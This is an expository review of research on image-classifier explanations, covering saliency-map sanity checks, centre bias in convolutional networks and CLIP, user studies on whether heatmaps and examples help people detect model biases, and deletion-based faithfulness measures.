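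Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, since their heatmaps hardly changed however many weights the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its ranking of pixels by signed attribution stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several more blocks were randomised, so a person judging by eye could have mistaken the heatmap for one from the trained network.

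In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing general about which pictures belong to which class, but Guided Backprop's heatmaps for handwritten digits still highlighted most of the digit. The study likened the methods that failed to edge detectors, which don't use a network.

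A bright centre in a heatmap could come from the picture or the network, unlike an outline that survives randomisation, which comes from the picture. If the object is in the middle of the photograph, the two sources are hard to tell apart. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* (ICML 2026) separates them using ablations, which change one component of the architecture at a time. It traces the bright centre to design choices that include zero padding and the growth of receptive fields. The effect is largely absent in vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons, which don't build up their output by sliding kernels over the picture through many layers.

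The paper also introduces a benchmark that moves objects into the corners and a Center-Shift Index, which measures how the heatmap's brightness shifts when the object moves. In untrained networks, the architecture still determined the pattern. Training moved the brightness only partly towards the object, so a user who moves a dog into the corner may still see a bright centre even if the network recognises the dog equally well in both places.

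A control with random weights can reveal whether a network's architecture produces the bright centre, but the result is ambiguous when the photographs are centred on their objects. According to *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, convolutional networks with random weights can locate objects surprisingly well. An untrained network's heatmap might therefore be bright in the middle because of an architectural bias towards the middle or because the network picks out the object. Running the control on pictures with off-centre objects or on random noise would distinguish between these explanations.

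### Networks that recognise centred objects better

Because of zero padding, a convolutional network does not recognise a dog equally well in every position, even though it applies the same kernels everywhere. The zeros mark where the picture ends. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two networks trained to classify photographs and trained a small additional layer to predict a fixed pattern of positions from their internal activations. One of the patterns was a central blob like the one Gupta and colleagues used. The predictions had a rank correlation with the blob of 0.94 for ResNet and 0.81 for the older VGG network. When the additional layer worked directly from the pixels, the correlation was about zero. The networks' activations reflected position even for an entirely black picture, where the correlation for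 ResNet was 0.95.

So the activations contain information about position, but this does not show that the classifier uses it. A later study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that zero padding supplied more of this information than padding with a reflection of the image, repeated edge pixels or a wrapped-around copy.

Training can turn information about position into a preference for the centre. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) trained networks with padding to produce a square in the middle of their output. Networks with larger receptive fields learned the square more exactly, because more of their outputs could detect the border. Randomly cropping the pictures during training prevented all the networks from learning the square, because the distance between the border and the target then varied.

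Training on centred objects can produce a severe centre bias in recognition. Szabó and Horváth placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to outline and identify them. Some networks were trained only on digits near the middle and others only on digits near the edges, but every digit was fully inside the picture. When the networks trained on central digits were tested on digits near the edges, their average loss, a measure of error, rose more than 16,000-fold. When the networks trained on digits near the edges were tested on central ones, their average loss roughly doubled.

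Networks trained on ordinary photographs, most of which are less strictly centred, also had trouble with off-centre objects. Szabó and Horváth took 100 pictures from ten classes of ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, and shifted each one until its object lay at the boundary. Whatever left the frame on one side came back in on the other. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 70.8% on ordinary ImageNet pictures to 7% on the shifted ones, and ResNet-50's fell from 72.1% to 5%. In one example, VGG-16 gave a junco, a small songbird, a probability of 74% in its original position. At the boundary, the probability fell to 0.7% and VGG-16 classified the bird as an ostrich.

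Shifting a picture this way also creates a seam where its opposite edges meet, and the seam might confuse the network. Szabó and Horváth reply that smaller shifts also create a seam but changed the classification only slightly. A hundred pictures are too few to measure accuracy precisely, but the drop in accuracy is much too large to be chance.

Two remedies raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the boundary pictures. Retraining with large random shifts raised it from 5% to 61% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about five points. Circular padding raised it to 65% with almost no loss on ordinary pictures. This second gain is partly a result of the network's design, because a network with circular padding processes a wrapped-around picture almost like the original. The gain may not extend to an ordinary photograph with a dog at the edge.

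### CLIP and the object beside the chair

CLIP is a family of models that match pictures with text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for a caption. CLIP then picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), Chew, Huang and colleagues tested 17 CLIP variants on 418 photographs of a small object with a chair, an armchair or a table. In 105 of them, the small object is on the furniture, which puts it near the middle of the frame. In the other 313, it is beside or under the furniture, and usually further from the middle.

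The models chose between four captions, which named the small object, the furniture, both (always the right answer), or something else. All 17 variants did worse on the off-centre pictures, by between 17.5 and 56 percentage points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 94.2% on central and 76.7% on off-centre pictures. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, which independent developers trained, scored 65.7% and 10.5%. Random guessing would give 25%, so a score of 10.5% means this model systematically chose a wrong caption. In the paper's main example, CLIP gives a high probability to "a pot and a chair" when the pot is central, but ranks "a chair" higher when the pot is off to the side.

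These photographs vary in more than position. An object under a table may also look smaller or sit in a less typical setting. Leaving out the "under" pictures did not change the results much, but Chew and colleagues also built a stricter test called GRID. They pasted a single object from a standard collection onto a textured background, either in the central cell of a 7-by-7 grid or in the outer ring, and kept the object's size and the background the same.

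The gap persisted in this test at every object size but was much smaller than on the photographs. For the smallest objects, four of the models averaged 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% in the outer ring, while their average gap on the photographs was 36 points. This may be partly because the small pasted objects were hard to recognise anywhere, which left less room for a gap. But the photographs also contain a large piece of furniture that competes with the small object, and the GRID images have no competing object. The large gaps may therefore reflect how easily CLIP overlooks an object when a bigger, more central one is present, and position alone may explain only a small part of them.

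Chew and colleagues then used two kinds of explanation to look for the cause. The first, SpLiCE, describes a picture's embedding as a mixture of the embeddings of words. If $x$ is the picture's embedding and the columns of $C$ are the embeddings of the words, SpLiCE finds the non-negative weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert Cw - x \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The first term makes the mixture resemble the embedding, and the second keeps the number of words small. For a photograph of a dog on a table, the words with the highest weights included "table" (0.121), "dog" (0.034) and "puppy" (0.018). With the dog at the side, the weight of "table" rose to 0.145 and no word for a dog was among the top eight.

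The second kind of explanation was an attention map. Many of the CLIP models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, represent each patch by a vector and use attention weights to mix information between them. Another vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and its final state becomes the picture's embedding. In the examples Chew and colleagues show, the class token's attention in the last layer concentrates on the table in the middle, while the vectors for some patches also attend to a bottle and a socket. They infer that the network registers the off-centre objects but loses them when the class token gathers information from the patches.

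To test this, they removed the class token's attention to itself in the last layer and scaled up its attention to the patches so that the total was again one.

| Test and model | Centre, before | Off-centre, before | Centre, after | Off-centre, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 76.2% | 49.2% |
| Photographs, OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 77.3% |
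| Photographs, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 68.6% | 25.2% |
| Photographs, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 89.5% | 48.9% |
| GRID, average of the four | 25.5% | 22.1% | 26.0% | 22.7% |

Off-centre accuracy on the photographs rose by 8.9 points on average, but central accuracy rose too, so the average gap shrank only from 36 to 32 points. On GRID the gap barely changed. Chew and colleagues take the improvement as support for their account of the cause, but their method keeps the ratio of central to outer attention the same. If the class token gives 50% of its attention to itself, 40% to the central patches and 10% to the outer ones, the method raises the central share to 80% and the outer share to 20%, which is still four to one. The result suggests that these models benefit from using more information from the patches in general. It is weaker evidence that too much attention to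 the middle causes the centre bias.

The finding that CLIP does worse with off-centre objects comes from CLIP's answers and doesn't depend on attention maps. The claim that the class token loses information about the objects is based mainly on explanations for selected pictures, with some support from the change in attention. SpLiCE is more closely tied to CLIP's behaviour than attention maps are, because CLIP chooses its caption by comparing embeddings. If the embedding had no trace of the dog, it would be hard for CLIP to choose a caption that mentions one. But a word may be missing from SpLiCE's explanation only because the penalty in its formula removed a small weight.

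*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* found that the heatmap's centre bias is largely absent in vision transformers, but vision transformers in the CLIP family still have a centre bias in the model itself, so one kind of bias can occur without the other. A central heatmap from a vision transformer is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the architecture than one from a convolutional network, although the subject may just be in the middle of the image.

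### Re-framing the photograph

Someone who knows that a classifier does better with centred objects can centre the bird when taking a photograph, or crop an existing photograph around it. They don't need to know whether padding, the training pictures or the class token is responsible. Cropping also makes the bird larger, which may help for a different reason, but a user who only wants the bird's correct name doesn't need to separate the two effects.

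Some evidence suggests that people want explanations for this purpose. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They showed each participant four types of explanation for the app's answers, including heatmaps. Participants said they would use such explanations to give the app better inputs, as well as to decide when to trust it, learn to identify birds themselves and send feedback to the developers. All of them wanted practical information that would help them work with the app.

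The study is evidence that people want such explanations, but not that the explanations help them. Kim and colleagues used mock-ups because they had no access to Merlin's models, and they recorded what participants intended to do rather than whether their photographs improved. Participants also liked heatmaps less than explanations that referred to parts of the bird, which they found closer to the way people reason.

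If a user centres the bird because of a central heatmap and the classifier has no centre bias, the user loses a few seconds and probably does no harm. The same mistake would be more serious for a developer, who might retrain a network to remove a bias it doesn't have and, as with Szabó and Horváth's shifted training pictures, lose accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Moving the object

On its own, a central heatmap for a photograph of a centred object supports very few conclusions. An accurate heatmap, an artefact and Gupta and colleagues' blob would all look like this. It is at most a reason to check the object's position.

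Moving the object into a corner gives the user two new observations, the new heatmap and the change in the classifier's probability. In the simplest cases, where only one cause is at work, they should come out as follows:

| Why the original heatmap was central | Heatmap after the move | Probability of the right class after the move |
|---|---|---|
| The subject was in the middle | Bright at the object's new position | About the same |
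| The architecture or method brightens the middle | Still bright in the middle | About the same |
| The model has a centre bias | Could be either | Falls |

The new heatmap helps to show whether the original was bright in the middle because of the dog or because of an artefact. If the brightness stays in the middle, where there is now only grass, and the classifier is as confident as before, most of the original brightness was probably an artefact. If the brightness moves with the dog, it was probably due to the dog.

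Neither heatmap shows whether the model has a centre bias. Software usually rescales each heatmap to a fixed range before displaying it, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does. If the whole map becomes weaker when the dog moves to the corner, rescaling hides the change. A user could then see a bright highlight on the dog even though the classifier has nearly stopped recognising it. If she looked only at the heatmap, she would wrongly conclude that position doesn't matter.

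The probability is the better evidence, since a centre bias means that the model recognises the same object better at the centre than elsewhere. The probability should fall across many pictures when the object is moved, and the move should not damage the object or change its size. Szabó and Horváth warn that cropping can cut off features or even whole objects when nobody knows where they are. If the probability falls consistently under these conditions, the model has the bias, whatever the heatmaps look like. The test doesn't show whether padding or centred training pictures caused it, so a developer who wants to remove the bias would still have to compare networks that differ in only one of these.

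## Do explanations help people find a model's biases?

The best-known evidence that explanations help people find biases comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who built a bad classifier on purpose and asked people how it worked. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

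The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

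| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a big change, but there was no control group of students who saw the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have identified the snow just by looking again, since both mistakes pointed to it and 12 students had already named it. But those 12 were also speculating about other patterns before they saw the explanations, and the students were much more certain afterwards. LIME probably caused some of the change, but the study can't show how much. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later version of the task that had control conditions.

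In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, online workers compared explanations from the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" with those from a cleaned-up version. Most correctly picked the cleaned-up version as the one that would do better in the real world. It scored 69.0% on new web pages about religion, against 57.3% for the original, although the original had looked better on messages from the old source. Other workers improved the original by deleting words that seemed irrelevant, in three rounds of under four minutes each. These experiments also had no group that worked without explanations. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems, so examples alone may not have been enough.

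### Noticing features without predicting outputs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) criticised these experiments for the missing comparison and ran one that included it. They showed 14 new pictures to 64 people with a technical background and asked whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each. For every new picture, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12.

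People with heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 pictures. Showing the network's scores made no significant difference. Both groups had trouble foreseeing errors. Participants predicted the output correctly for 79.4% of the pictures in which the network correctly detected the animal, but only 36.7% of those in which it missed one.

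The heatmaps had a larger effect on which features people thought mattered. Of the features people named, 83.9% were things a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% among people who saw no heatmaps, who more often mentioned the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but have no particular location in the picture. The network had no planted bias, so the study measures how well people understood the network in general. Still, it suggests that people who use heatmaps to look for biases will mainly find themselves looking for ones about parts of objects.

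*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether better heatmaps would help more by including idealised ones, drawn by simple rules to point towards the right answer. The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest into seven groups. One group saw no explanations. Each of the other six saw one type of heatmap (SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or idealised), either for the 32 practice examples only or for the test pictures too.

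In one task, participants judged which of two networks was more likely to classify a picture correctly. Both were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had been trained on wrong labels and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. People without explanations chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Those who saw idealised heatmaps in both practice and the test chose correctly 75.6% of the time, although the difference between the two networks' heatmaps always revealed the answer. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps only in practice scored 80.0%, and those who also saw them in the test scored 48.9%. None of these groups differed significantly from the group without explanations after correction for multiple comparisons. With about six people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it shows that people can fail to use a heatmap even when it contains the answer.

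Participants also described the networks in their own words. Five of the 12 people with idealised heatmaps mentioned the mistakes about cars, compared with one of the six without explanations and three of the 24 with ordinary heatmaps. A second task was to predict whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. When the network had found no bus or train, blurring didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without explanations described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with ordinary heatmaps did. One person who had seen Grad-CAM maps wrote instead that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The groups were small, but the results suggest that heatmaps can distract people from patterns they would otherwise notice in the inputs and outputs.

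### Comparing examples

If people can learn this much from inputs and outputs, an explanation has to do better than a well-organised set of examples. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* with two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal is made of eight blocks, and the position of its legs determines which kind it is. In the training pictures, the animal's colour helped indicate its kind when the legs were ambiguous, and the shape of the blocks also tended to differ between the two kinds. Background colour and posture were unrelated to kind.

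Because the researchers generated the pictures, they could establish the trained network's actual biases by changing one attribute at a time and measuring the effect on its answers. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of the answers, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

The study had 240 online participants, 192 after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. One group saw 50 pictures sorted into columns by the network's score, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another saw counterfactuals, pictures altered step by step so that the network's score changed. A third saw concept-based explanations, which highlighted parts of pictures matching patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's activations. Everyone judged whether each of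 five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Correct answers about | Sorted examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
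| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Participants given concept-based explanations did worse than guessing on every attribute. Colour, shape and posture all belong to the same body, so highlighting the body can't show which of them matters. Some participants pointed this out, and one had expected the highlighting to cover only the legs and part of the spine if leg position mattered.

Counterfactuals did about as well overall as the sorted examples, but the two groups made different mistakes. More people found the colour bias with counterfactuals, probably because they could watch the colour change as the score changed. But more people also wrongly thought that the background mattered. The method that generated the counterfactuals had altered the background very slightly, and of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

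The sorted examples failed mainly on colour. Many people expected a relevant attribute to separate the two animals perfectly, so they took a blue Stretchy as proof that colour didn't matter. Most of them missed the bias. A bias often makes an answer more likely without determining it, and someone who dismisses a cue at the first exception won't find that kind of bias.

### Biases people are not looking for

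Sixt and colleagues told participants which five attributes to consider, but a developer checking a new model has no such list. Adebayo and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by telling some participants about possible cues and telling the others nothing. The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user has defined in advance. The median ratings were as follows:

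| Participants saw | Not told, unbiased model | Not told, biased model | Told, unbiased model | Told, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants clearly rejected the biased model only when they knew about the possible cues and had TCAV results. Among participants who had not been told about the cues, explanations lowered the biased model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants shown influential training pictures gave the unbiased model the same rating.

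Ratings like these may also understate what people noticed, because someone can notice the cue and still not think it disqualifies the model. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

TCAV's success depends on somebody thinking of the concept first. When Adebayo and colleagues left the planted cue out of the concepts they tested, the results for biased and unbiased models did not differ significantly. TCAV also struggled when the cue was a blurred background rather than a visible tag or stripes, even when they tested for blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues. But its evidence comes from a score for explanation methods, and a person may not notice a difference that the score detects.

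People can also find a bias they haven't been warned about if it causes mistakes. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine-learning practitioners examine a classifier of ten bird species. The tool they used offered heatmaps, lists of the features the classifier used, and a table of the species it confused. The researchers had planted several cues. For example, every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the classifier had learned to recognise hooded mergansers by the water in the pictures.

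Two-thirds of the practitioners identified problems, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much the explanations helped. They concentrated on species that the classifier often got wrong. This could lead them to notice the classifier's reliance on the cactus, because some test pictures of gila woodpeckers had no cactus and the classifier got those wrong. The test pictures of mergansers did have water, so the classifier got them right by relying on the water. The practitioners did not think to look for this kind of bias unless the researchers prompted them, though some found one while investigating something else. Some assumed that whatever a heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified picture must be relevant.

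One reason may be that people don't examine explanations for answers they already agree with. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often did not read explanations in detail, and that their attention depended on how surprising the explanation was. This contradicted the study's assumption that participants would examine every explanation equally carefully and notice if one revealed a bias. A biased model will rarely surprise people if it usually gives the answer they expect.

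### When a random heatmap does as well

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) shows how little attention people can pay to what a heatmap contains. In its experiment, 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Some worked alone, and others also saw a network's guess, with or without a heatmap. Some heatmaps came from that network and mostly highlighted the face. Others came from a different network, which had learned to use the brightness of the background, and a third set consisted of random blobs near the edge of the picture.

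| What participants saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the heatmaps seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and its own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and the background network's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the network's guess made people more accurate, but adding a heatmap of any kind didn't significantly change their accuracy or how closely they followed the network. Introducing the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, with no heatmap, led to the same average error as showing its real heatmaps. Some participants noticed the problem, and one complained that the highlights were "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another noticed it too but went along with the guesses because the ages sounded mostly right.

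Chu and colleagues did not ask participants to look for a bias, and the network that guessed ages did not have the bias that the background heatmaps suggested. Participants were therefore right to ignore those heatmaps, but they had no way of knowing that. If the network had judged age by the background, the same heatmaps would probably not have made them trust its guesses less.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) found that even randomly highlighted words increased people's trust in a classifier of deceptive reviews. Increased trust is therefore no better a test of an explanation than plausibility is.

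### How prior beliefs distort the results

People in these studies already have their own ideas about how to recognise a wolf or answer a question. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, connect this with belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by what one already believes rather than by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animal can fly, it follows that no bird can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

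Belief bias can make an explanation look useful even when participants ignore it. If a classifier labels 90% of pictures correctly, a participant who ignores the explanations and always predicts the correct label will be right about the classifier's output 90% of the time. Researchers may then conclude that she understands the classifier, even though she only knows how to do the task herself. Alqaraawi and colleagues avoided this by including many of the network's errors. Their participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

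González and colleagues showed the problem by using a model whose answers people couldn't predict from their own knowledge. They trained it to answer questions about a passage by picking the first place where the question's last word appeared, and compared it with an accurate model. Participants tried to predict each model's answer, then saw its actual answer.

| Explanation | Correct predictions, accurate model | Correct predictions, last-word model |
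|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without explanations, people gave the true answer three times as often as they predicted the last-word model's answer. They did not work out the model's simple rule even though they saw its answer every time. Integrated Gradients looked like the better method for the accurate model, but plain gradients were better for the last-word model, so testing only an accurate model would have led to the wrong choice of method for finding this fault.

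The jump from 16% to 69% is some of the best evidence that an explanation can reveal what examples don't. However, participants saw highlighted words on the same question whose answer they were predicting, so some may have chosen a highlighted word without learning the rule. The answer was not always obvious, because the researchers highlighted the ten words with the highest attributions for the start of the answer and the ten with the highest for its end.

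Prior beliefs also matter when people choose between models. Participants who saw explanations from the accurate model and the last-word model picked the accurate one 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the alternative was a mediocre model that behaved more sensibly, they were still right 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% with Integrated Gradients, which is hardly better than guessing. Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments resemble the easier comparison, with the last-word model. Most people already know that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and students who have taken a machine-learning course are likely to be suspicious of a snowy background. The success of these experiments doesn't show that people would find a cue that looked like a good reason.

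González and colleagues suggest including models of varying quality, giving people less reason to hurry, and using invented subjects that nobody has beliefs about. Peeky and Stretchy are an example of the last approach. Invented subjects make a study fairer but less like ordinary work, where knowing the subject can help people recognise that a cue is illegitimate.

### Discriminatory models

Beliefs are likely to matter even more when the cue is race or gender. Two recent studies used charts and other explanations of models with social biases. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared charts that stated how strongly, and in which direction, each feature affected the output with charts that left this implicit. The explicit charts improved people's understanding of the model by 0.68 standard deviations, but increased perceived bias by only 0.22 and reduced trust by 0.26. The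 study only compared chart styles, so it doesn't show what people would have noticed with no explanation.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) is about material that makes people trust an explanation without giving them good reason to. The researchers showed 83 online participants explanations with one of three levels of this material, then checked the participants' comments for signs that they had noticed discrimination by race or gender. As the title indicates, the added material led people to support models they should have rejected. Adding to an explanation can therefore make a bias harder to find, even one of a kind most people have heard of.

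### Which biases people find

People were best at finding cues that they could see and name, especially when the cue caused mistakes. They often found these cues by comparing examples, without an explanation. Nearly half of the students named the snow before they saw an explanation, and most people could tell from sorted pictures alone that block shape mattered and the background didn't.

Explanations helped most when people couldn't work out the bias from examples alone. The colour of the invented animals mattered mainly when their legs were ambiguous, and the last-word rule was unlike anything a human reader would do. In both cases, the explanation showed people the feature that mattered by changing or highlighting it. Heatmaps can't do this for every bias, since several attributes may occupy the same part of a picture.

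None of these experiments tested a centre bias, which heatmaps alone cannot establish. Sorting pictures of dogs by the classifier's score might work better, because off-centre dogs would tend to get lower scores. People would still need to allow for exceptions and have enough off-centre pictures to notice the pattern.

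## Do more faithful explanations reveal biases better?

Researchers usually compare explanation methods by measuring their faithfulness, which requires no human participants. These measurements help in choosing a method for finding biases only if methods that score higher also reveal more biases. Two studies tested whether they do, one by having participants study heatmaps and the other by running an automatic test on hate-speech classifiers. In both, the usual measures poorly predicted which explanations revealed a bias.

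### Learning to predict a biased classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested whether heatmaps helped them predict a model's outputs. One of the three tasks repeated the husky and wolf study with a similar classifier, which relied on the background. Another used a classifier for leaves from two plant families, and the third used a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

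Participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They did this three times. Some saw only the pictures and answers. Others also saw heatmaps for the pictures they studied, and each person's heatmaps came from just one of six attribution methods. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually in each picture, computed without the model. Each group had about 30 people per task.

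Participants saw no heatmaps during the test, so the heatmaps could help only by teaching them something about the model that applied to new pictures. In the husky and fox tasks, the model got half the pictures wrong, so a participant who just named the animal would correctly predict the model's answer only half the time.

The result is a Utility score:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without them}}$$

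A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. Combining the three sessions gives these results:

| Studied with | Accuracy, huskies and wolves | Utility, huskies and wolves | Utility, leaves | Utility, foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control map | 58.6% | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradients | 65.6% | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
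| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the husky and wolf task, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. This is stronger evidence than the original study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which had no such comparison group. On the leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients brought significant improvements. No method helped with the foxes.

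The control maps did not help, but there is no good evidence that they did harm. Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group's score of 0.95 that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but that score reflects a loss of 3 percentage points, for which they report no significance test. In the same comparison, with groups of about the same size, Integrated Gradients' gain of 9.5 points was not significant, so a loss of 3 points is very unlikely to have been. On the leaves, the control group did slightly better than people without explanations.

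Utility scores are also hard to compare between tasks, because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without explanations. It is 1.62 for the huskies and wolves but only 1.33 for the leaves, where people got 75% right without explanations. SmoothGrad has a higher Utility score on the huskies and wolves, even though it eliminated a smaller share of people's errors there (about 32%) than on the leaves (40%).

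### Deletion as a measure of faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, Colin and colleagues used deletion, the most common measure for heatmaps. It removes the picture's pixels step by step, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If $p_k$ is the probability after step $k$ of $n$, then

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k$$

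A low score counts as faithful, because it means that the probability fell quickly when the highlighted pixels disappeared.

Deletion did not predict Utility. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Insertion, which restores pixels instead of removing them, did not predict Utility either. Nor did μFidelity, which checks whether removing groups of pixels with larger total attributions causes larger drops in the model's score.

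Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful. But they compared only six methods on each task, and with six points a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. They could therefore have missed a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

Deletion can also favour heatmaps that people can't use. Suppose two heatmaps explain why a classifier labelled a picture "wolf", one by marking the snow as a solid area and the other by marking thousands of scattered pixels that affect the classifier's score. Removing a quarter of the picture in scattered pixels leaves a speckled image unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so the probability of "wolf" might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. Removing the same number of pixels from the solid area leaves some snow intact, so the probability might fall only to 0.6. The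 scattered heatmap would get the better deletion score, although only the solid one would make most people think of snow.

The score also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that this choice heavily affects both deletion and insertion scores, and how they rank attribution methods. For example, a method that uses black pixels internally has an advantage if the test also uses black. Retraining the classifier on the altered images would make them less unlike its training data, but the test would then evaluate a new network rather than the one the user wants to understand.

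### What did predict Utility

Colin and colleagues looked for other reasons why some heatmaps helped more. One possible reason was simplicity, which they estimated from the size of each heatmap's compressed file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but there was no clear result for the leaves.

The size of the cue may matter too. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for the huskies and wolves and among the most useful for the leaves. Snow covers a large area, which a gradient map breaks into specks. The leaf classifier seems to have used veins and edges, which a gradient map can show but Grad-CAM's coarse cells blur. If so, the best method depends on the size of the cue, which someone looking for an unknown bias doesn't know in advance.

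Their main explanation for the foxes is that heatmaps show where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was, the same problem that Sixt and colleagues' participants had with highlighted bodies. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. Similarity was high for every method on the foxes, and they propose a threshold above which heatmaps stop being useful. In their own figures, though, Integrated Gradients helped people significantly on the leaves despite having a higher similarity there (0.41) than most methods had on the foxes.

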